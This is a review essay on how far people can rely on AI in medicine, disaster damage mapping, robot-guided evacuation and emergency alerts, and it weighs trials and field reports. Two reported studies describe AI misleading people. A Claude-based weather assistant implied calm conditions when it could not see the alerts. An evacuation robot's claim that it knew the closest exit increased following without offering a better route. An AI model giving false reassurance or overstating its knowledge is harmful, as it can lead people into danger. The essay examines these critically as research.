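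*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. Doctors without AI could not look anything up, so the study probably overstates the benefit over normal working conditions. One of its authors works for the company that makes the system.

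Unusually, the AI also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without its influence. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of the consultations in which they could see it and in 38.8% of those in which they could not. Some cases mislead both doctors and AI, so automation bias can explain at most the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance.

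The models have also improved. DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a language model outperformed physicians on several clinical tasks. The model was from OpenAI's o1 series, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, and newer models have since replaced it. The same level of scepticism therefore does more harm than it used to.

### Language models in real clinics

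Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic, where the patient is waiting and the AI has only the information somebody has typed. Two large studies in ordinary care took place at Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to ask, provide most of the care there. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, checks their notes during the visit and raises an alert if it detects a possible mistake.

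Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits the tool, which double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Devex reports that the first study, of nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, which matters more to a patient than an error in the notes. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool,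 but the interval ran from 13 fewer to one more. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions justified in 284 cases.

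By these totals, underreliance was the main fault. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice that the experts had not rated as appropriate, so at least 634 involved good advice. The officers fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those, so in at least 439 cases they set aside some or all of a good recommendation without a reason that satisfied the experts. They may have had reasons that the record doesn't show, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Even so, the pattern differs greatly from that in Qazi and colleagues' experiment, where bad advice was common and physicians often followed it.

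A trial in two Chinese hospitals gives weaker evidence about reliance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot interview patients and write a report, including a preliminary diagnosis, for the specialist they were about to see. Among 2,069 patients, consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on other patients, and it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that specialists did not just copy the AI. But the result is an average over hundreds of notes, so it could easily fail to detect a doctor who followed a few wrong reports. The trial also did not measure whether the diagnoses were right.

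### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who use AI every day might become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked for this effect in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

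A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, particularly if doctors had begun to use AI for the patients they were most worried about. Detection may also vary with the season, or it may have been falling already. The researchers adjusted for some patient differences and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

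If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. People used to a screen that marks growths may look less carefully when the marks are absent, and might recover after a few weeks without AI. Three months of data are not enough to tell a temporary habit from a lasting loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign centres to introduce AI at different times and measure unaided detection throughout. Sánchez, who searched four databases up to August 2026, found no other study that measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI.

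Even a real loss would not necessarily outweigh the benefit. Suppose AI raises detection by g percentage points when endoscopists use it, and routine use lowers detection by 6 points when they don't. If they use AI in a share s of procedures, overall detection improves when

s × g > (1 − s) × 6

The gain in detection from AI, g, was about 9 percentage points in Wang's trial and 14 in Repici's. With a gain of 9 points, detection would improve overall if endoscopists used AI in more than about 40% of procedures. With a gain of 14, they would need to use it in more than about 30%. The calculation assumes that fading skill doesn't also reduce detection when endoscopists use AI, though it might if they guided the camera less carefully.

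Trainees may be at greater risk than experts, because they might never acquire the skill. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. In the experiments with wrong suggestions, experienced doctors resisted best. If trainees learn with AI from the start and never gain that experience, fewer doctors may eventually be able to catch its errors, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

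### Failures that no single clinician can see

Even a doctor who judged every case perfectly would miss some AI failures. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in 2021.

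The Epic model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, while raising false alerts for about 159 others.

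A doctor who looked after 50 of these patients would see about nine alerts, one of them correct. She would probably conclude that the model raises too many alarms. She would also treat two or three patients with sepsis whom the model had not flagged, but she would have little reason to see them as the model's errors because she saw no alert. A hospital can count both kinds of error easily by comparing its alerts with its patients' final diagnoses.

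Epic has since revised the model, so the 2021 figures describe an older version. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The older version is still a good example of how a weak system can spread when each hospital assumes that someone else has tested it.

Bias between groups of patients can be just as hard to notice. In another study that Sánchez reviews, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as less in need. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected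 from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who saw one patient's score at a time could not have discovered the bias, and the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

### How the harm compares with the benefit

In medical imaging, the studies that found benefits are much larger and better designed than those that found harm. MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, while the main experiments on misleading AI involved 27 radiologists and ten readers. The evidence on lost skill comes from 19 endoscopists, without random assignment. Sánchez warns that this difference may reflect how researchers design trials more than the true balance of benefit and harm, because they usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit and seldom look as hard for harm.

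The difference in size matters less than it seems, because the studies answer different questions. The small experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong. A trial of a whole screening programme measures the overall result, which already includes any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI had not marked them. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, G the gain in sensitivity on the cancers it marks and H the loss on those it misses. Then:

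Change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × H

The AI in Lehnen and colleagues' study missed 13 of 115 cancers, so m was about 11%. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, H, the loss on cancers the AI missed, was 32 points. Sensitivity in MASAI rose by 6.7 points overall. With these values of m and H, that would require a gain of about 11.5 points on the cancers the AI marked. The estimate is rough because it combines results from three countries and different ways of working, but it shows how a large loss on a few cancers can coexist with a clear improvement overall.

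The evidence on language models is more mixed. The trials that found better diagnoses involved a few dozen physicians and written or simulated cases, much like the trial that found harm from planted errors. The only large trial to follow patients' outcomes, in Kenya, found no clear benefit and no sign of danger. It is therefore still uncertain whether current systems do patients more good than harm in open-ended diagnosis.

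The average also stays favourable only while the AI performs as well as it did in the trial. With the same rough figures, AI would lower the sensitivity of breast screening if it missed more than about 26% of cancers, and it missed 35% in the cases that Taib and colleagues selected. A new mammography machine or a different population could raise a system's miss rate towards that level without any radiologist noticing. A screening programme would find out only by following the women it had cleared and counting the cancers that appeared later.

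## How far can responders rely on AI maps of disaster damage?

Unlike the people who run a breast-screening programme, an emergency manager may never learn how much an AI missed. After a hurricane, damaged buildings that an AI map leaves out can go uncounted, because inspectors reach only some buildings and often can't share their findings with other agencies. The manager also has to decide within hours where to send crews.

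CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, labels damaged buildings and roads in drone photographs. It is a useful case because its developers have published its failures in the field as well as its test scores. Florida responders used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that this was the first use of AI to assess building damage from drone images during a federally declared disaster.

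### From the flight to the spreadsheet

At recent disasters, drone teams brought back between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than specialists on the scene could study. CLARKE reduces the images to one label per building:

1. A drone team photographs the area. In Florida, the teams flew where state and local agencies needed them, and the researchers used whatever images suited the model.
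2. Mapping software stitches the photographs into a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. The researchers lay building outlines over the image. The outlines come from a database compiled before the disaster.
4. The model estimates the damage at each pixel inside an outline and combines the results into one label: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or unclassified (no building is there).
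5. The researchers inspect the output and send maps and spreadsheets to emergency managers.

To develop and test the model, 130 people labelled 21,716 buildings from ten disasters. The researchers built the model using 17,624 of the buildings, from six disasters, and kept the 4,092 from the other four to test how well it would work on a disaster it had not been trained on.

They measured this with the macro F1 score. For a single label, such as "destroyed", F1 combines precision (the share of buildings given the label that deserve it) with recall (the share of buildings deserving the label that get it):

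F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 100 buildings are destroyed and the model labels 80 as destroyed, 50 of them correctly, its precision is 62.5% (50 of 80), its recall is 50% (50 of 100), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.56. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all five labels, giving each label equal weight even if it applies to few buildings. CLARKE's model had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

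This doesn't mean that 55% of the labels were right. The score also penalises the model about as much for labelling a destroyed house "major damage" as for labelling it "no damage", although only the second mistake is likely to keep a crew away. So a manager can't tell from the score how often crews would drive past a collapsed house.

In the two hurricanes, the model labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. But Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that they waited about a day for each set of images because internet connections in the field were poor and other work had priority. During Debby, the emergency operations centre had only one specialist who could work with digital map files, and that person was soon overloaded. The researchers then added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which managers could open on any computer.

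### What went wrong at Dekle Beach

After Hurricane Helene, a field team photographed Dekle Beach, a small community on Florida's Gulf coast, and compressed the image to send it over a weak connection. Each pixel in the compressed image covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres in the other Helene image. The model had been trained on much sharper images, but it still gave every building a damage label. The researchers judged the results invalid and withheld them.

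When the researchers later obtained the full image and ran the model again, the labels changed for 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6%). The building outlines also did not line up with the roofs, so the researchers moved them by hand, which changed the labels for 18 buildings (39.1%).

The percentages measure how often two runs of the model disagreed, since nobody had checked the labels against the buildings. But when two runs label the same building differently, at least one of them is wrong. Labels changed for 38 buildings with the sharper image, so one of the two runs made at least 19 mistakes. The test score barely reflected such problems, as misaligned outlines lowered macro F1 on the test images only from 0.554 to 0.524.

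A manager working without the researchers might have noticed that the picture was blurred or that the outlines sat beside the roofs instead of on them, but only on a map that showed the photograph under the coloured outlines. After Debby, the team supplied two maps, one of which did not include the photograph. A spreadsheet of addresses gives no visual clues. The formats that managers find easiest to use can therefore leave out the best evidence that something is wrong.

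A spot check could also have exposed a failure this large. If 19 of the 46 labels were wrong, a manager who checked five buildings at random would find at least one mistake about 94% of the time. He would need a crew nearby or residents he could phone, because the blurred photograph would not show him much either. Spot checks are less useful when mistakes are rarer. On a large map with one wrong label in ten, five checks would find no mistakes 59% of the time.

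### Ninety-one practitioners and one question

An exercise with Florida officials in April 2025 led to formal training that June, according to DroneXL's *AI drone tech CLARKE maps disaster damage* (2025). Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised that the practitioners asked only one question about the model's evaluation. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing work and match the products their agencies already used.

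This could be a sign of misplaced trust. People who don't ask how often a system is wrong may assume that somebody else has checked, as hospitals seem to have assumed with the Epic Sepsis Model. But the number of questions is weak evidence of what people believe. The instructors had already explained the system's limitations and which way it tended to err, so the audience may have had less to ask. Of the 21 people who completed a survey afterwards, nine expected to use CLARKE in the coming hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. Those answers don't show blind trust, although the respondents may not have been typical.

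Their interest in workflow was also sensible. A map that nobody at the emergency centre can open is useless however accurate it is, and they could not have used macro F1 to decide whether to send a crew to a particular street. Workflow also affects accuracy. The model failed at Dekle Beach because of how people sent the image and which outlines they used, so a practitioner who asked what image resolution the system needed would, in practice, have been asking about its accuracy.

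The lack of questions about errors matters more if the researchers are no longer there to inspect every result. Manzini and colleagues say they can't oversee every future deployment, and they want models that warn users when errors are likely. That September, Texas A&M University (2025) offered a two-hour course on the system's blind spots and the height and resolution at which drone teams should take pictures. Participants had to pass a written test. The test can show that managers know the limitations, but they may still fail to recognise a bad map during a storm. Showing them the two sets of Dekle Beach labels side by side might help more, as demonstrating a particular failure did in Ventura and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions.

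By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). The university says the technology is moving from research demonstrations into operational use in Florida. In the same article, Tom Manzini, one of the developers, says it delivers assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours". In 2024 that speed applied only to the analysis, because the images took about a day to arrive.

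Manzini and Gottron explain in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the developers have since adapted CLARKE to run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. A field team can then process the full image on the spot, which removes both the main delay and the reason for compressing the picture. But the team could also use the system without the remote researchers who caught the bad output from Dekle Beach, so whoever runs the laptop would have to check for such errors.

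### Who knows the true damage?

CLARKE's test score measures how well the model's labels match those people gave after looking at drone images. Inspectors make the official damage assessments by visiting buildings, but privacy rules often keep their records from researchers. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) identified 11 public datasets for training damage models on overhead images, and none used inspectors' labels.

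They then tested whether people give a building the same label when they see it in different images. They took 15,814 buildings from Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey that already had labels based on drone images. Other people labelled the same buildings from satellite images on the same damage scale, without seeing the drone images or labels. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images. Even when the researchers chose the satellite label that best matched the drone label, the two differed for 29% of buildings. When they used the satellite image closest in time to the drone image, the labels differed for 32%.

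Labels from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, so inconsistent labelling probably explains little of the difference. But that figure may be too low, because reviewers looked at all the satellite images of a building together and could make the labels match.

The satellite labels put about 21% more buildings in the "no damage" category than the drone labels did, while the totals for "destroyed" were not significantly different. The gap is probably due to image quality, since drone images are about ten times sharper and show missing roof tiles that satellite images blur. The drone labels could also be wrong, because neither view shows all the flood damage inside a house.

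A satellite model that reproduced its human labels perfectly could therefore still disagree with drone labels for 29% of buildings. This limits what a manager can conclude from any accuracy figure based on images alone. The disagreement also matters when agencies use the labels to decide who gets aid. The CLARKE course teaches managers how its labels correspond to the standards of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but Manzini and colleagues say the relationship between damage scales for aerial images and those for ground inspections is undefined. The institute behind CLARKE is now comparing drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian, which should provide a better test.

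### Satellite maps after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

Ground surveys after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey allow a more direct check of AI damage maps. Microsoft worked with the country's disaster agency to map damage in four cities, using satellite images from the first three days. *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 3,849 buildings were damaged or destroyed.

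*The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared Microsoft's map with other records. The map's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the damage grades that people at the European Union's Copernicus emergency service assigned from satellite images, but only 0.29 with official ground assessments. Satellite images taken from directly overhead often show only a building's roof. The model scored one building in Antakya as 0% damaged, but engineers who visited it found very heavy damage to its sides.

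People reading satellite images had the same difficulty. The Copernicus labels matched the official records for 96.1% of buildings on whether the building had collapsed, but they missed 50.3% of the collapsed buildings. Both figures can be true because most buildings were still standing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 buildings have collapsed. Someone who misses 25 of them and wrongly reports 14 others as collapsed is right about 961 buildings, or 96.1%. The official records were also still changing when the mapmakers copied them, so some of the misses may be errors in the records.

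Direct Relief, which supplies medical aid, wanted to know which health facilities the earthquakes had damaged, which a city-wide total doesn't show. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared Microsoft's model with one from Google and the UN World Food Programme. Of 492 hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies in three cities, Microsoft's model marked 51 as damaged and the other marked 21.

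The researchers could check accuracy for only 38 facilities, of which seven were damaged. They also tried a neighbourhood method, which ignored each facility's own label and marked the facility as damaged if it stood in one of the worst-hit areas.

| Method | Damaged facilities found (of 7) | False alarms (of 31 undamaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, individual building | 3 | 2 |
| Google, individual building | 3 | 1 |
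| Microsoft, neighbourhood | 5 | 4 |
| Google, neighbourhood | 4 | 5 |

With so few facilities, the true detection rate of either model on individual buildings could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. More worryingly, both models did worst on the facilities with the best evidence of true damage. The researchers had reports from the ground for the dialysis centres, and Microsoft's model found none of the four damaged centres while Google's found one. Microsoft's model found all three damaged hospitals and Google's found two, but the researchers had used satellite images themselves to determine which hospitals were damaged. They think the models did worse on dialysis centres because the centres are smaller and closer to other buildings.

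The models also missed some of the worst damage. The researchers reviewed images of 50 facilities for errors and found 11 mistakes about damage, six of them involving buildings that seemed to have collapsed completely. Direct Relief's *After disaster AI models support rapid understanding of health facility damage* (2025) calls the approach promising but says many questions must be answered before response agencies can fully trust it.

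### Which decisions can the maps support?

A manager has more reason to trust these maps when they mark a building as damaged than when they mark it as undamaged. In the Turkish sample, 18% of the 38 facilities were damaged. That share was 60% among the five that Microsoft's model marked as damaged, but still 12% among the 33 it marked as undamaged. The sample is small, but it shows why using such a map for triage is risky.

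Choosing a neighbourhood requires less accuracy than choosing a building. Robin Murphy, who helped to develop CLARKE, says in Tech Briefs' *AI powered action for rapid disaster response* that responders needed to see quickly whether "this neighborhood is nearly completely damaged". A model that misses many damaged buildings can still rank neighbourhoods correctly if it misses about the same share everywhere. Suppose one district has 60 damaged buildings and another has 30. If the model finds 43% in both, it will report 26 and 13, and the manager will send crews to the right place first. But if it finds 43% in the first district and 90% in the second, perhaps because trees hide more of the roofs in the first, it will report 26 and 27, which puts the wrong district first. The manager should therefore check whether the images were equally clear in both districts before comparing the counts.

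Responders may find it easier to judge how much to trust route maps than damage maps. A crew that meets a fallen tree on a road marked as clear learns of the mistake at once and can warn others, while a wrong "no damage" label on a house may go unnoticed for weeks. In exercises, Florida's emergency managers strongly preferred CLARKE's maps of passable roads, according to Manzini and Gottron.

Decisions that are hard to reverse need an inspection on the ground. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, people assessed damage from drone images instead of visiting the buildings. Manzini and colleagues recount that some of these assessments were wrong and that repairable houses were demolished as a result. After relying too heavily on virtual inspections once, the agencies rejected them for future disasters, though they might still have been useful for other purposes. The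 National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) adds that FEMA assessed damage remotely instead of in person during the pandemic, and that some Louisiana residents did not receive money they were eligible for. People made these mistakes without AI, but AI mapping could make similar ones for thousands of houses in minutes.

No trial seems to have tested yet whether AI damage maps improve responders' decisions. Manzini and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not meaningfully measured CLARKE's impact. Researchers could run a trial as an exercise based on a past hurricane for which inspectors' records exist. Some managers would get the AI map and others only the photographs, and a few of the maps would contain a fault like the one at Dekle Beach. The researchers could measure how soon crews reached the worst damage and how many managers noticed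 the faults before acting on the maps.

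## Do people follow AI warnings and rescue robots when they should?

People escaping a fire have much less time to judge an unfamiliar system than an emergency manager studying a damage map. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen make mistakes.

### A robot guide and a staged fire

A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. In the main experiment, the robot took half of the 26 participants straight to the room. It led the others into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

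The volunteers then read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it go wrong. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it go wrong, there would still be a one-in-18 chance that all 13 followed it.

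Following the robot was not clearly a mistake either, because the hallway participants had come in by was full of smoke and another way out may well have looked safer. Follow-up tests with 16 more people give better evidence of overreliance. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's account of the study, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), adds that some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. Across all versions, only three of the 42 participants left through the marked exit, according to R&D World.

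The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: the students might have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the study. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner, one of the researchers, notes that participants gave the emergency low ratings for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Those who never saw the sign did not choose the robot over it, so part of the result may be due to inattention rather than excessive trust.

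Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, sent a robot to the door of a university dormitory. The people it met did not know they were in an experiment, so a wish to finish the study cannot explain their behavior. When the robot posed as a food-delivery robot, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Seven of the eight people who thought it might be a bomb threat still helped it enter.

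### Robots in virtual emergencies

Online experiments seemed to contradict the results of the staged fire. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and choose before each whether to use a robot guide. When the robot performed poorly in the first maze, self-reported trust dropped by 53%. Trust and use of the robot were closely correlated (0.745), unlike in many of the studies discussed earlier. But people were slow to recognise some failures. In pilot tests, some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

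*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an experiment with a virtual office fire. The experiment varied whether the robot had made a mistake earlier, whether a crowd was running the other way, and whether one robot led people to the exit or several robots pointed the way in turn. The table gives the share of people who followed the robots.

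| What people had seen | One robot leads to the exit | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

The virtual and physical results are closer than they first appear. The volunteers in the staged fire saw no crowd, and in the most similar virtual condition 60% of people followed a robot that had made a mistake. A crowd reduced the share of people who followed the robot more than a mistake did, so a robot that performs well with one person in a corridor might fail in a busy shopping centre.

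The robot's wording also matters. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) added a message from the robot to the hardest condition, which had both a mistake and a crowd. Without a message, 12% of people followed the robot. A simple request to follow raised the share to 22%, though this increase could be due to chance. When the robot said it knew the closest exit, the share rose to 44%. The two exits were equally far away, so this claim increased reliance without giving people a better route. A longer explanation attracted no more followers and delayed people by about seven seconds.

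Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative, because people often ignore alarms. In the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. An authoritative robot might have persuaded them to leave, but people would also be more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Wagner's first principle is therefore that nobody should deploy such a robot until its developer has shown it will do no harm. He also reports that physical experiments have had mixed success in confirming the results of virtual ones.

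### Why most warnings of a rare hazard are false

Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable, given its record. Suppose an AI system forecasts each day whether a town will flood, and floods occur on 20 days in 10,000. On a sensitive setting, it warns of 95% of floods and raises a false alarm on 2% of days without a flood. On a strict setting, it warns of 80% of floods and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of days without a flood.

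| Setting | Floods with a warning | Floods missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% |
| Strict | 16 | 4 | 20 | 44% |

The sensitive setting is wrong on only about 2% of days, but ten of every eleven warnings are false because dry days far outnumber floods. It may still be the better choice. Compared with the strict setting, it warns of three more floods and leads to 183 more evacuations. If everyone obeys, it is worthwhile when evacuating before a flood prevents a loss more than 61 times the cost of an evacuation. That could easily be true of a flash flood that would kill people in their homes, but not of one that would only flood a few cellars.

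But people may not keep obeying the warnings. The number of people protected is proportional to the number of floods with a warning times the share of people who comply. The sensitive setting therefore protects more people only if compliance stays above 16/19, or 84%, of its level on the strict setting. If 60% of residents would obey warnings on the strict setting, at least 51% must obey them on the sensitive one.

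Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms reduce compliance. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

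The casualty figures deserve more weight, because people may not do what they say in a survey. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The survey suggests that any effect might be limited partly because people who don't know how often warnings are wrong can't adjust their behaviour to it.

### Who checks the forecast or alarm?

Having a person check each alarm before the public hears it can reduce false alarms without missing many more events. In California, software searches images from more than 1,000 cameras for smoke, and staff at the state fire agency confirm a possible fire before they send crews. In the flood example, suppose a checker dismissed 95% of the false alarms and one of the 19 true ones. That would leave 18 true alarms and ten false ones, so 64% of the alarms would be right instead of 9%.

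The check works because a person looking at the picture can often tell smoke from fog or dust. Nobody can check a flood forecast by sight, because the flood has not happened yet. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that Google's AI predicted extreme river floods up to five days ahead at least as reliably as a leading global system estimated them on the day. A forecaster can compare such a prediction with river gauges and other models, but that takes more skill than recognising smoke. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center likewise consult Google DeepMind's cyclone model alongside conventional ones and write the official forecast themselves. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share the same data.

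### Alerts written with language models

Anyone in an emergency office can bypass these checks by asking a chatbot for a warning. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports a case from October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, so he published a chatbot-made graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" of high winds. The graphic was inaccurate, but a meteorologist spotted the problem only after it was published. According to Bittle, most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, though experts believe its use is already widespread.

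Language models could also be useful, because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs. A model could help with the wording while a forecaster remained responsible for the facts, but the graphic in Alabama got the facts wrong.

A chatbot can also make people feel safe when they are not. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested a preparedness assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude in 69 cases where the US National Weather Service had issued an alert. When the assistant could see the alerts, it never implied that conditions were calm. With a neutral prompt and no access to the alerts, it implied this in 38% of cases. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see the alerts did not lower the rate (45%, a difference that could be chance). It never explicitly denied that there was an alert, so a user would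 have had no explicit false statement to check.

Even with access to the alerts, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases with no alert when given a neutral prompt. With the prompt designed for actual use, it raised none. The same model can therefore give false reassurance or false alarms, depending on its data and instructions, and a resident who sees only the answer cannot tell which setup produced it. One person labelled all the responses, and the study did not test how the public would react to them.

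People might take an alert less seriously if agencies disclose that AI helped to write it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that such a label made news headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. Readers assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that an AI label did not make policy arguments less persuasive. Neither study involved an emergency. If assuming that AI wrote the whole text makes people distrust alerts, naming the forecaster who checked it might prevent some of that distrust.

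### Delegating triage to a system with similar priorities

After a disaster with many casualties, medics may have to choose between patients when no choice is clearly right. The In the Moment programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) examined whether people would more readily delegate such choices to an AI that shared their priorities.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured four tendencies:

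- how much the person considers a patient's moral responsibility for what happened
- how much they favour patients from their own unit
- how much they put their own safety first
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have

The participants then saw decisions by three AI systems. One was configured to resemble their profile, another was configured to differ from it, and the third had no such setting. They rated their trust in each decision-maker and chose which they would rather delegate to.

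People trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so resemblance accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the matched system and the one with no setting, they picked the matched system 85% of the time. Both results can hold because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. The 85% also does not mean that the medics would hand over the decision if they could keep it.

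Sharing an AI's priorities is a sensible reason to delegate decisions about values to it. This settles some of the questions that Benk and Sokol argued calibration leaves out, such as which of two flooded districts should get the only helicopter. But shared priorities are not evidence that the AI can recognise internal bleeding. A medic who favours their own unit may also prefer an AI with the same bias, and the patients who are treated later as a result have no say in that choice.

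British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025 with simulated mass casualties. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. This separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about AI, but it also means the trial cannot show how willing medics would be to delegate to a system they knew was an AI.

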